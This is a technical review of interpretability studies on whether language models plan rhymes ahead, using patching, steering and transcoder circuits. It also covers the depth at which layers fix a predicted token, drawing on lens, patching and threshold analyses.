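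The remaining possible explanation is size. Jacopin puts Haiku at two to three orders of magnitude larger than the models in the stress test. Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They could redirect rhymes from the end of the first line only in the 8 and 14 billion parameter models, where about 40% of lines took the new rhyme. This is consistent with a size threshold above the range Jacopin tested. But size can't be sufficient, because Ma and Rui found that the newline had almost no effect in several far larger models, with Gemma-3-27B as the exception.

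The main dissenters, Maar and colleagues, report implicit planning in models from 1 billion parameters up. The disagreement is partly about position, because their steering worked consistently at the last word of the first line, where it would also affect a model that improvises. Another of their findings is harder to explain by improvisation. When they gave the models second lines without the first line or the final word, every model completed them with a word from the intended rhyme family more often than chance. Planning would explain this, but so might a shared subject, since a first line about a bird's wing makes a second line about singing likely even if the model has not planned the rhyme.

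Jacopin considers three explanations for the stress test's results. Planning at the newline may begin only in larger models, the small models may hold a plan in a form that the methods missed, or they may choose the rhyming word only when they reach it. The patching result is strong evidence against the second explanation, at least for Gemma 2 2B. An earlier version of the paper presented the third as a finding, but the reviewers objected that it was inferred from a failure to find a plan. The published version reports only that the tests did not recover one.

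This is why Jacopin calls the result a boundary condition and not a refutation. None of the experiments involved Haiku, and a null result in models of up to 2.6 billion parameters is compatible with everything Lindsey and colleagues reported about a much larger one. It does mean that one cannot assume a model that rhymes has stored the rhyme at the newline. Jacopin proposes next finding the smallest model in which the full Haiku result appears, including the features on the newline. Researchers can do part of that search with activation patching, which doesn't require a transcoder, in any open model that fits on their hardware.

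## The end of the line in larger open models: rhyme word or newline

After reading the first line of a couplet, a model can get the rhyme either from the last word of that line, which attention heads can still read, or from the newline after it, if heads have already copied the word's sound there. A model that relies on the word itself doesn't need to work out the rhyme until the end of the second line. If the sound is already stored at the newline, the model could use it to plan the second line before starting it.

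A model can produce good rhymes by reading the rhyme word directly. McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, found that the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct does this. They asked it for words that rhyme with "clean", then patched each attention head in turn with its output from a run that asked about "track". One head in layer 12 accounted for 0.48 of the difference between the two answers, and the next best head for 0.19. The layer 12 head attends from the end of the prompt to the word that needs a rhyme and copies information about its sound. The task has no line of verse to plan, but it shows that a model needs little machinery to rhyme at the last moment.

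Claude 3.5 Haiku represented candidate rhymes at the newline, but the tests on models of up to 2.6 billion parameters found no rhyme plan there. Researchers can look for such a plan at the newline in larger open models, where they have full access to the hidden states.

### Readable in three models, used in one

Ma and Rui examined both positions in Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, the largest models they tested from three families. On average, the rhyme came eight tokens after the newline. In general text, probes predicting a token that far ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, probes at the newline did far better than that in all three models and clearly beat probes at the first words of the second line. In Gemma-3-27B, accuracy was up to 38 percentage points higher at the newline than at the next token.

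The probe results alone would suggest that all three models plan. For the patching test, Ma and Rui wrote five pairs of prompts that differ only in the rhyme word: doom and dread, bliss and joy, dark and night, grief and pain, fright and fear. They replaced the hidden state at one position with the state from the other prompt in the pair and sampled 20 lines per pair. The table gives the share of lines, with 95% intervals, that rhymed with the other prompt's rhyme word when Ma and Rui replaced the state at every layer at once.

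| Model | State replaced at the rhyme word | State replaced at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% (67–83) | 1% (0–5) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% (77–91) | 67% (57–75) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% (66–82) | 2% (1–7) |

These intervals are too narrow because they treat the 100 lines behind each figure as independent, but only five pairs of prompts produced them. The contrast at the newline is large enough that this hardly matters.

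The 67% for Gemma-3-27B is more impressive than it may look, because the original rhyme word was still in the prompt. The first line ended in "fright", the newline's state came from a line ending in "fear", and the second line rhymed with "fear" about two times out of three. So when the rhyme information at the newline conflicts with the rhyme word itself, the model usually follows the newline.

In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, later tokens take the rhyme from the rhyme word rather than the newline. Ma and Rui also patched one layer at a time and report that swaps at the rhyme word worked throughout the network in both models, though the effect has to vanish at the very top, where no further layer can read the altered state. A swap in an upper layer comes too late to change what the newline has already copied from lower layers, so if the second line still takes the new rhyme, later tokens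 must be reading the word and ignoring the copy. How far up this holds is less certain, because Maar and colleagues found that steering at the last word worked mainly in the lower layers of every model they tested, including the Qwen and Llama models.

### The transfer in Gemma-3-27B

In Gemma-3-27B, the effect of patching moves from the rhyme word to the newline around layer 30 of 62. The effect at the newline peaks at layer 33, where 63% of lines took the new rhyme (95% interval 48% to 78%). The interval treats each of the five pairs as one observation, and it is wide because the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%.

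Ma and Rui found the same pattern with steering. They averaged vectors over 100 lines for each of ten rhyme sounds, and steering with these vectors at the newline produced the target rhyme in 85% to 95% of lines across layers 30 to 40. Steering unsurprisingly beat patching here, since they scaled the vectors to 1.5 times the natural difference between two rhymes.

To find out what carries the rhyme from the word to the newline, the attention heads in layers 27 to 45 were ranked by how much of their attention goes from the newline to the rhyme word. Three heads put about 95% or more of their attention there. Swapping the outputs of the top one, two or three heads at the newline changed almost nothing, but swapping the top five redirected 46% of lines. All five are in layers 28 and 30, just below the depth at which the newline becomes effective.

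A steady rise in scores can look abrupt in a count of sampled lines, so the jump from 0% at three heads to 46% at five doesn't necessarily mean that the last two heads do something special.

A head's output at the newline could also reflect things other than the rhyme word, so Ma and Rui isolated the route with a method called path patching:

1. They ran the "fright" prompt with only the state at the rhyme word taken from the "fear" prompt, and recorded what the five heads then wrote at the newline.
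2. They ran the "fright" prompt again, unaltered except that the recorded outputs replaced those of the five heads at the newline.

In the second run, information about "fear" can reach the second line only through the five heads and the newline. Still, 57% of lines took the new rhyme, about 90% of the 63% that Ma and Rui got by replacing the newline's whole state at the best layer. Random sets of heads and a control set built around the comma had no effect.

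The 90% is a rough figure. The two prompts differ only in the rhyme word, so path patching and the simpler swap should put nearly the same outputs into the newline. The gap between 57% and 46% is therefore probably mostly noise, and Ma and Rui report that the interval on the recovered share extends past 100%. They also chose the set of heads that scored highest. The rate was 47% with ten heads and 32% with fifteen.

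Swapping the outputs of the MLPs at the newline redirected none of 100 lines. The transfer therefore depends on attention, which moves information between tokens, rather than on new computation by those MLPs. This test left the original rhyme in the attention heads' outputs, so it can't rule out that the MLPs refine what the heads deliver. But these results don't suggest that the model selects a particular word at the newline, because the success rates count any word that rhymes with the substitute.

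### Commas and other limits

The evidence for this transfer comes from five pairs of prompts and one task. The prompts that Ma and Rui list also supply the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so a swap at the newline can't succeed merely by changing the next word. But for the same reason, the experiment can't show whether a new rhyme would have changed how the line opens.

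Differences in tokenization weaken the comparison between model families at the end of the first line. The first lines end in a comma, and the Qwen and Llama tokenizers merge the comma and the newline into one token. Gemma's tokenizer keeps them apart, so only Gemma has a separate newline token. Swapping the comma's state in Gemma-3-27B had almost no effect, so the comma carries no usable rhyme information in that model.

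Tokenization is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The smaller Gemma-3 models also split the comma from the newline, yet their newlines had no effect on the rhyme. The example lines in Maar and colleagues' paper end without a comma, as in "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick". Prompts like these don't produce the fused token, but newline steering was still weak in the Qwen and Llama models.

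### Steering 23 models

Maar and colleagues ran the broadest survey, covering 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma2, Gemma3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. They added their averaged vectors, scaled to 1.5 times their natural length, to one token, either the last word of the first line or the newline. They tested 20 pairs of rhyme families, with 20 new first lines per pair and 50 samples per line. For every model and pair they kept the layer and position that worked best, so their main results are best cases.

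Steering at the last word worked in nearly every model, producing the target rhyme about as often as the model rhymes correctly without steering. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhyme poorly to begin with. Steering at this position would also work on a model that improvises its rhymes instead of planning them.

At the newline, the effect was pronounced only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, in both their base and instruction-tuned versions. In the layer-by-layer results in the paper's appendix, some other models respond slightly to newline steering in a few middle layers, but only these two respond strongly. Ma and Rui also single out Gemma3 27B, using different prompts and a different main method. They did not test Gemma2, so the result for Gemma2 9B comes only from Maar and colleagues.

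Maar and colleagues found a feature that fits this role in Gemma2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary model that splits a hidden state into sparse features much as a transcoder splits an MLP's computation. The feature is active on words that rhyme with "night". It also tends to be active on the newline after a first line ending in such a word, but not on the newline after the second line, where no further rhyme is due. Steering at the newline from an "-eep" feature towards this one produced the new rhyme in 832 of 1,000 lines. Llama 3.1 8B has a similar feature for "-ight" words, but it isn't active on the newline.

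### Both sources remain in use

Ma and Rui describe the change around layer 30 as a handoff from the rhyme word to the newline. An experiment by Maar and colleagues on the same model, Gemma3 27B, shows that the handoff is incomplete. They blocked all attention from later tokens to the rhyme word, to the newline, or to both. The model could still rhyme well when only one was blocked, but not when both were.

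The two findings are compatible. Ma and Rui changed the rhyme word's state only from a given layer upwards and left the newline intact, so later tokens could take the original rhyme from the newline. When Maar and colleagues hid the newline, later tokens could still read the rhyme word at every layer, including those below 30. So the newline is normally the main source of the rhyme in the upper layers, but later tokens can use the rhyme word when the newline is hidden. None of these experiments hid the rhyme word from Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, so they don't show whether either model can rhyme from the newline's copy alone.

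In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues also traced how the rhyme gets from the end of the first line into the second. They steered the newline at layer 27 and looked for places around the middle of the second line where the steered and unsteered models disagreed strongly about the next token. After "And stood for years, enduring", for example, the unsteered model favours "every trick", to rhyme with "brick", and the steered one favours "sun and rain". They then turned the steering off and gave two attention heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31, the outputs they had had under steering. If d is the difference in logits between the two continuations, the share of the steering effect that the heads recover is

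(d patched − d unsteered) / (d steered − d unsteered)

For the "brick" couplet this is (4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6), or 89%. Over four couplets it ranged from 59% to 93%. In one of the four, the two heads closed two thirds of the gap but left the original continuation slightly ahead. Four hand-picked cases can't show how often these heads matter. But the cases concern words before the rhyme, so the heads help shape the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

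The two heads in Gemma2 9B read out the rhyme information, attending to both the newline and the rhyme word, whereas the five in Gemma-3-27B write it into the newline. MLPs in layers 30 to 39 then use the heads' output to predict particular words. This doesn't conflict with Ma and Rui's null result for MLPs, which concerns the newline rather than the tokens of the second line.

The information that passes through the newline in these models seems to be mainly about sound. Maar and colleagues tried to steer both Gemma models towards a particular word, "night" or "light", after a line ending in "tight". Steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, a smaller effect than steering between rhyme families had. Only a handful of prompts were suitable for estimating the steering vectors, so poor estimates may explain some of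 the weakness. Still, the result contrasts with Haiku, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline.

### Why steering worked here and failed for Jacopin

One of the six methods that failed in Jacopin's April paper also steered with averaged differences between rhymes.

The position of the intervention explains a lot. A vector applied at the end of the first line changes the information that attention heads later retrieve for the rhyme. Jacopin intervened at the final prompt token, which is too late to change that information, so the heads can still retrieve the original rhyme from the first line.

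The measures differ just as much. Jacopin needed one chosen word to become the model's top prediction, and the word the model would otherwise have predicted typically led the chosen word by about 25 logits. Maar and colleagues counted every sampled line that ended on any word in the target rhyme family. Their own trouble with "night" and "light" shows how much harder it is to get one specific word, even in models with ten times as many parameters.

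Jacopin's use of a small base model can't be the main reason, since last-word steering worked in other models of about that size. Neither Jacopin nor Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect at the newline in small models.

In September, Jacopin tried to replicate the steering result on 3 of the 23 models, but steered at a fixed layer four fifths of the way up the network. Maar and colleagues had searched all layers and found that the best ones for steering at the last word were usually low in the network. In Llama 3.2 3B, Jacopin's steering cut the rhyme rate from 60% to 30%. Jacopin treats this as a reproduction of the main result, but the drop reflects lines that lost their old rhyme, whereas Maar and colleagues counted lines that gained the new one.

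Jacopin also objects that a multiplier of 1.5 means different things in different models, because the vector's length ranged from 4 in Llama 3.2 1B to 116 in Gemma 2 2B. Raw length overstates the problem, since the vector is the difference between two averages from the same model. A multiplier of 1 therefore always moves a state by exactly the distance between the average for lines with one rhyme and the average for lines with the other. Jacopin also found that, even with the size of the push matched, steering raised the rhyme rate in Gemma 2 2B and lowered it in Llama. This result is harder to dismiss and is a good reason not to rank models by how well they steer.

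### A late look back in Qwen3

None of this shows when, in the course of the second line, a model without a plan at the newline turns to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen traced this in Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They collected 985 first lines on 43 topics, let each model complete them, and kept up to 100 couplets per model in which it had rhymed. For each one they built a circuit of transcoder features, working backwards from the rhyme word. One couplet from the 14-billion-parameter model reads "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid". In the larger models, the same sequence kept appearing:

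1. The model begins the second line with little sign of the coming rhyme.
2. Partway through, features that signal the approaching end of a line of verse become active.
3. These cause attention heads to look back to the end of the first line, where "end of line" features mark the spot, and to bring over features for the rhyme sound, such as "-ayed".
4. The sound features stay active until they help to produce a rhyming word, after which "end of line" features close the line.

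Interventions support each link. Hanna and Ameisen classed a feature as "near end of line" if at least seven of its ten strongest activations came two to four tokens before a newline. When they raised these features to five times their usual strength from the third token of the second line onwards, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens early, sometimes producing several rhymes in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they set the features to minus five times their usual strength, the same models rhymed fewer than 20% of the couplets they had rhymed without intervention. The text stayed fluent, so the intervention had not simply broken the models. Suppressing the "end of line" features on the first line had a similar effect.

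They then identified the five heads whose attention to the first line fell most when the "near end of line" features were suppressed, and redirected that attention to the start of the text. The rhyme rate fell again but stayed 20 to 30 percentage points higher than after suppressing the features, so these heads account for only part of the mechanism.

The method explains the rhyme better than the words before it. A circuit traced back from "laid" shows what contributed to "laid", so it would miss a faint influence of the rhyme on "flickers". The claim that the line begins with little planning is therefore an interpretation of these circuits, not a separate measurement. The early rhymes are stronger evidence because they show that the timing depends on a signal that normally arises late in the line.

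A model that works this way is close to improvising, because it retrieves the rhyme a few tokens before it needs it rather than at the start of the line. Hanna and Ameisen still credit the 8 and 14 billion parameter models with forward planning, because changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme in about 40% of lines. Their definition requires only that an earlier representation cause the later word. The sound features on the first line meet that requirement even if the model doesn't use them until near the end of the second line.

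The two heads in Gemma2 9B show similar timing. They attend to the end of the first line from every token of the second, but Maar and colleagues found that they influence the next token only at certain points, usually towards the end of the second line. The rhyme therefore seems to affect the wording mostly in the last few tokens, whether the model stores it at the newline or at the rhyme word.

### Does the rest of the line lead to the rhyme?

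The two groups nevertheless reach opposite conclusions about backward planning. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism", present in models with 1 billion parameters or more. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that Qwen3 models do not do strong backward planning when they write couplets.

The groups agree that changing the rhyme changes the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen measured how many tokens a steered line shared with the original before the two diverged. In the 8 and 14 billion parameter models, steered lines diverged earlier than lines produced by ordinary random sampling. But the changed words do not necessarily prepare for the new rhyme, and the groups tested for preparation in different ways.

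| | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen |
|---|---|---|
| First line during the test | removed | kept |
| Steering during the test | off | on |
| Comparison | intended rhyme family against the average of the others | steered wording against original wording |
| Result | above chance in all 23 models | no clear advantage for the steered wording |

In Maar and colleagues' regeneration test, the model supplies the last word of the second line. On ordinary lines, a shared subject could explain its success. Lines written under steering are a better test because the first line, and therefore the subject, stays the same while the rhyme changes. On these lines, the models supplied a word from the new rhyme family about as often as they supplied one from the original family on unsteered lines.

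This answers most of the objection about subject matter, but not all of it, because words that rhyme can also be related in meaning. "Night", "light" and "bright" are, so a vector averaged over lines that end in such words may push the second line towards darkness and light. A model could then guess "light" after "bathed in a golden" because of what the line is about. Rhyme families such as "-it" or "-ip", whose words are less related in meaning, would give a clearer answer, and it would help to see the steered results for all the models broken down by rhyme family.

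Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the wording of the steered second line made the new rhyme more likely. They kept the first line in the context, continued steering towards the new rhyme, and gave the model either the original second line or the steered one, each without its last word. The model supplied the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, although the larger models did so slightly more often after the steered line.

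They also tried both versions without steering. The original wording led to the original rhyme almost every time, while the steered wording led to it only about 60% of the time. The near-perfect score is an artefact, because they had kept only couplets that rhymed, and greedy decoding was bound to give the original rhyme from the original wording. The gap between the two rates is therefore not good evidence that each wording suits its own rhyme.

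Differences between the models can't explain the disagreement, because Maar and colleagues also got a positive result on Qwen3. The tests differ in what they can detect. With the first line gone, the model has only the wording to use, and even a slight bias towards the rhyme will raise the score above chance. With the first line present and steering on, the model has a much more direct source for the rhyme. Suppose steering works fully in 40 couplets out of 100 and fails completely in the other 60. The ending is then almost certain in every couplet, and a modest influence from the wording would change few of them. The first test could therefore detect a real but small effect that the second would miss.

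The interventions also differ. Hanna and Ameisen changed only the features that their rules identified as carrying rhyme sounds, and they say those rules miss a fair number, so some of the original rhyme probably survived and kept influencing the line. Maar and colleagues added a vector that shifts everything that distinguishes the two sets of lines, which makes their intervention more effective but also more likely to change meaning as well as sound.

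So "universal" and "weak" partly answer different questions. The regeneration results support the claim that, in every model tested, second lines contain some information about their rhyme. They don't show that the wording does much to make the rhyme possible. They also don't show that a plan forms at the newline, since a model that attends back to the rhyme word mid-line could produce the same results. Hanna and Ameisen's result limits how large the effect can be in Qwen3 but allows for short preparations. They found these in a minority of couplets, where the 14-billion-parameter model had a feature for "night" active before it wrote "in the night".

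The most direct way to settle this would be to run the regeneration test on the lines that Hanna and Ameisen steered. If Qwen3 filled in the new rhyme more often than chance without seeing the first line, the preparation would be real but too weak to detect when a better source is available. If it didn't, the steering effect might come from the meaning that averaged vectors carry along with the sound.

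## How deep in the network content becomes fixed

The couplet experiments mostly test at which token a rhyme becomes available. Another approach is to look at a single token, usually the last one before the word of interest, and track that word through the layers to find the depth at which the choice stops changing.

### Reading a prediction at every layer

The first tool for finding the layer at which content becomes fixed was the logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in a 2020 blog post. Nostalgebraist suggested that a model starts from a guess and refines it, but gave no measurements. In 2022, Geva and colleagues showed that the top-ranked word often stops changing before the last layer, while later layers still adjust its lead over other words. The tuned lens followed in 2023.

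Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used tuned lenses in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* to measure how GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B refine their predictions across layers. The models continued Wikipedia passages that broke off at random points. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most frequent tokens ranked first in more than 75% of cases, though such tokens make up only about a third of the model's final predictions. About 80% of these top-ranked tokens no longer ranked first by the last layer. Rare tokens that ranked first at the first layer were almost always replaced.

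In the early layers, the tuned lens mostly predicts frequent tokens, while the logit lens mostly predicts rare ones, probably because it can't decode those layers' states properly. To check whether the tuned lens is biased towards frequent words, Gupta and colleagues retrained it with the weight of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common prediction in the early layers.

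But a tuned lens is trained to predict the next word as well as possible from each layer's state, and if the state holds little information about that word, the best prediction is a frequent word. The result is therefore good evidence that the first layers have computed very little about the next word, and weaker evidence that the model initially predicts "the" and later revises that prediction.

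### How much depth a word needs

Gupta and colleagues also recorded the layer at which the model's eventual choice first reached the top rank. The table gives approximate averages for two 32-layer models.

| Predicted token | Pythia-6.9B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | 5 | 5 |
| Complete one-token answer to a factual prompt | 15 | 20 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | 20 | 20 |
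| First token of a longer factual answer | 25 | 25 |

Determiners appear early partly because of how arrival is measured. If the lens returns a frequent word at layer 5 in almost any context, it will be right whenever the final word happens to be that one. Gupta and colleagues found a similar ordering when they recorded the last time a word entered the top rank, but this measure has the same problem, because a default that turns out to be right never has to change. These words may therefore settle early even if the model has not made an early decision.

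The pattern within a single answer is harder to dismiss. In three-token answers such as "New York City", the first token reached the top rank in Pythia-6.9B at about layer 27 on average, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. The averages come from partly different prompts, 409 for the first token and 924 for the third, but the gap is large.

The first token may need more depth simply because it is the least predictable, since each later token can draw on the part of the answer already in the text. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model may instead need the depth to anticipate the rest of the answer, but their results for wrong answers favour the simpler explanation. When the models recalled a wrong fact, the later tokens still needed fewer layers than the first. But unlike longer correct answers, longer wrong answers did not need more depth than one-token answers, even though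 they have just as many tokens to anticipate.

Reasoning models show a similar split between easy and hard tokens. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined an answer by GPT-OSS-120B, which has 36 layers. Words such as "and" and "is" came close to their final probabilities in fairly shallow layers, while the tokens after "+" or "=" and the answer, "13", did so only in deeper layers. When "13" recurred later in the text, it emerged at progressively lower layers. The paper counts a token as settled once its distribution first comes within a fixed distance of the final one, even if it later moves away again, so the measure doesn't establish when the model commits to a token.

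*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which a token settles at the earliest layer from which the top-ranked word stays the same through the final layer. Across six models with 7 to 21 billion parameters, between 33% and 85% of tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers, depending on the model. The share was highest in gpt-oss-20B, where the median token settled 87% of the way through the layers.

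The lowest depth comes from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which tended to repeat itself. In one run of 2,048 tokens, it used only 45 distinct ones. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so this figure may be a poor guide to ordinary writing. Hu also used the logit lens, which can miss a choice that a middle layer holds in another form, so the depths are more likely too high than too low.

In Hu's data, the probability distribution over words moved gradually towards its final shape. Its entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread, dropped in the middle layers, before the top word became stable. Apparently, the range of likely words narrowed before the final choice was fixed.

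### First the options, then the answer

The same order appears more clearly in tasks with a fixed set of answers. Gupta and colleagues tested models on four such tasks, including exam questions with options A to D and film reviews to label "positive" or "negative". The valid labels rose to the top ranks in the first half of the layers, then competed with one another in the second half. On the film reviews, Pythia-6.9B on average ranked "positive" above "negative" until the last layer, whatever its final answer.

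Gupta and colleagues checked this using activation patching instead of a lens. They copied the state at the last token of a review prompt into the same layer of an exam prompt. When they did this in the lower layers, the model still responded with an answer letter, but in the higher layers it responded with "positive" or "negative". In three of the four models, this change occurred where the tuned lens first showed only valid labels in the top ranks. In Llama3-8B, the lens placed the change too late because an invalid label, such as "neutral" or a lower-case letter, held one of the top ranks.

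This experiment locates the depth at which the state fixes the set of labels. Locating the depth at which it fixes the choice within that set would require swapping states between two exam questions with different answers.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, argue that the choice within the set is abrupt. They used the logit lens to rank the options across the layers of four models, on 100 questions from each of four datasets, and looked for the layer where the eventual answer rose most steeply in each model's average ranking. This layer was usually 56% to 80% of the way through the network: layer 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, 20 of 32 in Mistral-7B, 25 of 36 in Qwen3-4B and 32 of 40 in Granite-3.3-2B.

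The best example is Qwen3-4B on commonsense questions, where accuracy jumped from 0.26 to 0.87 at this layer and ended at 0.86. Most of the questions seem to have switched at the same depth, because accuracy would have risen gradually if each had switched at a different one.

Elsewhere the evidence for a single decision is weaker. Even a smooth curve has a steepest step, so finding such a layer in each model proves little. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on one dataset rose from 0.59 to 0.74 after the supposed decision. On another it fell from 0.41 to 0.32, so at least nine of the 100 questions went from right to wrong in the remaining layers. When Roman numerals replaced letters as the answer labels, Qwen3-4B reached only 0.57 at layer 25 and climbed to 0.77 by the end. The questions were the same, so some of the abruptness seen with letters may come from how well the lens decodes a given label.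 Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal made no interventions that could settle this.

### How a steady shift can flip a choice

Probes and lenses often show content building up smoothly across layers, while patching experiments find almost no effect below a certain layer and a full effect above it. Both results can be true of the same network because a probe measures how far the state has moved, while a patching experiment usually records which word comes out.

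Suppose a model with nine layers has to choose between "tea" and "coffee". On one prompt, each layer adds 0.8 to the logit difference in favour of "tea". On another, each layer adds 0.8 in favour of "coffee". An experimenter runs the coffee prompt and, after layer k, replaces the last token's state with the one from the tea prompt. The new state brings k steps towards "tea". The remaining layers still read the coffee prompt through their attention heads and take 9 − k steps back:

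logit(tea) − logit(coffee) = 0.8·k − 0.8·(9 − k) = 1.6·k − 7.2

| Swap after layer | Lead of "tea" in the inserted state | Final logit difference | Probability of "tea" | Greedy output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | −4.0 | 2% | coffee |
| 3 | 2.4 | −2.4 | 8% | coffee |
| 4 | 3.2 | −0.8 | 31% | coffee |
| 5 | 4.0 | +0.8 | 69% | tea |
| 6 | 4.8 | +2.4 | 92% | tea |
| 7 | 5.6 | +4.0 | 98% | tea |

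The output flips between layers 4 and 5 even though a probe would show the lead growing by the same amount at every layer. The flip can also come later than halfway up. If each of the top three layers added 1.6 instead of 0.8, the two words would tie after a swap at layer 6, and "tea" would win only from layer 7, 78% of the way up. A late threshold is therefore what we would expect if the upper layers contribute more to the final scores.

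Several experiments found thresholds in this range. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) examines models that answer questions about images. It pairs a two-option prompt that a model answers correctly with a three-option version that it gets wrong, and swaps the last token's whole state between them. On average, inserting the state from the correct run fixed all the wrong answers from about 60% of the network's depth onward, and inserting the state from the wrong run began to spoil correct answers at about 64%. These figures are based on how many answers changed, so a steady build-up across layers could have produced them.

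*We Can Predict Which Layer Will Matter Most* (2026), self-published on the repository Zenodo, reports a similar transition at 62% to 71% of the depth in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. It also reports large shifts in the margin between answers at the transition, which would go beyond what the tea example predicts.

Some patching experiments find no threshold. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) found that swaps at single layers had an average effect near zero at every depth of LLaMA-2 13B and a full effect at every depth of StableLM-2 1.6B. These results make it unlikely that all transformers commit at the same fraction of their depth.

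The layers in the tea example add the same amount whatever state they receive, so the example leaves out one possible source of real abruptness. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes experiments that gradually move the state after the first layer from one prompt's value towards another's. The output barely changes until the state crosses a boundary, then changes quickly. Models with random weights show no such boundaries.

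Jacopin found something similar in factual recall. When he scaled the difference between the states for two countries and added it, the next one or two layers absorbed most of the change unless the scale factor exceeded about 1.2. So a network can itself contain thresholds, but experimenters have to plot the logit difference, not just the chosen word, to find them.

Probe accuracy is also an unreliable guide to which layer is decisive. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares probe accuracy with the damage from removing the direction that the probe uses. In Pythia-410M, on an artificial task, accuracy peaked at 98.8% in layer 22, but removing that direction did the most damage in layer 9. Accuracy and damage peaked at different layers in every pretrained model in the comparison.

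### When the subject stops mattering

Jacopin makes a much stronger claim about depth, that the model decides early and no later layer corrects the decision. Jacopin calls this prolepsis. Part of the evidence comes from factual recall in Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers. Jacopin took 89 pairs of prompts about different subjects, all of which the model answered correctly, and replaced states at the subject's tokens with those from the other prompt.

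| Layers of the swap | Changed answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 134 of 596 | 22.5% |
| 8–11 | 105 of 596 | 17.6% |
| 12–15 | 0 of 596 | 0% |

Jacopin concludes that the factual decision is irrevocable by layer 12. The finding that no swaps changed the answer is solid, with a 95% interval that ends at 0.6%. But even swaps in the lowest layers, where replacing a subject is nearly the same as rewriting the prompt, changed fewer than a quarter of the answers. Jacopin probably replaced one token at a time, since there were 596 swaps for 89 pairs, and this would leave the rest of a longer name intact.

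The larger problem is that the swaps change only the subject's tokens, while the model produces its answer at the last token. The decline may therefore mean that information has moved to other tokens, as it does around layer 30 in Gemma-3-27B, rather than that the answer has become fixed.

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, tested both ends of such a transfer in Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and copied one hidden state from that run into the Dallas run. Copying the hidden state at the city's name changed the answer only up to layer 24, while copying the one at the last token changed it only from layer 25 onward. The information that determines the answer had moved from the city's name to the last token.

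The layer at which the move happens also depends on the task. In the same model, when the prompt named a country and asked directly for its capital, the country's token stopped affecting the answer from layer 22 onward.

The Dallas prompt also shows that a readable word can be weak evidence of commitment. "Texas" is readable at the last token from layer 23, just before "Austin" appears there. Yet when Zahedi and colleagues replaced only the Texas component at that token with another state's, the model gave the other state's capital in at most 8% of cases. The same replacement at the city's name succeeded in 92%. The model works out the capital from the copy of "Texas" at the city's name, and the copy at the last token contributes little.

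Jacopin's decline therefore shows that by layer 12 the later tokens no longer depend on the subject's own states. Swapping the last token's state in layers 12 to 15 would show how far the answer had developed by then.

### Trying to correct a choice

Jacopin also directly tested whether a commitment can be reversed in Gemma 2 2B. At the last token of an unfinished poem, he again injected the feature for "around" from layer 22 upwards. He then injected a feature for "back" in layers 23 to 25 only, at up to twice the strength.

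| Strength of "back" | Probability of "around" | Probability of "back" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.457 | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 5 | 0.472 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 | 0.486 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 15 | 0.499 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 20 | 0.509 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

"Around" stayed far ahead, and one attention head in layer 21 that Jacopin had identified as carrying the choice didn't respond to the correction at all. Jacopin takes both as signs that the commitment was fixed.

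The head in layer 21 stayed constant because of how the experiment was designed. Jacopin injected "back" in higher layers, and information only moves upwards, so the head couldn't have responded.

The correction seems to have been working, but "back" started too far behind "around". Every five units of strength multiplied the probability of "back" by 11 or 12, a steady gain of about 2.5 logits. Over the range that Jacopin tested, the lead of "around" over "back", measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, shrank from 20.2 logits to 10.5. If the trend continued, "back" would overtake "around" at a strength of a little over 40. "Back" was also at a disadvantage because Jacopin had suppressed the poem's natural rhymes to favor "around" but did not suppress "around" to favor "back".

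A choice can also persist without a mechanism to protect it, because a vector added to the hidden state stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Zahedi and colleagues demonstrated this in Gemma-3-4B by adding a word's output direction, scaled to the same length as the state, to the last token's state. On all four tasks, the added word became the top prediction in at least 90% of cases from layer 6, 7 or 8 onwards, so the direction survived more than 25 further layers. Random directions of the same length succeeded in at most 4% of cases.

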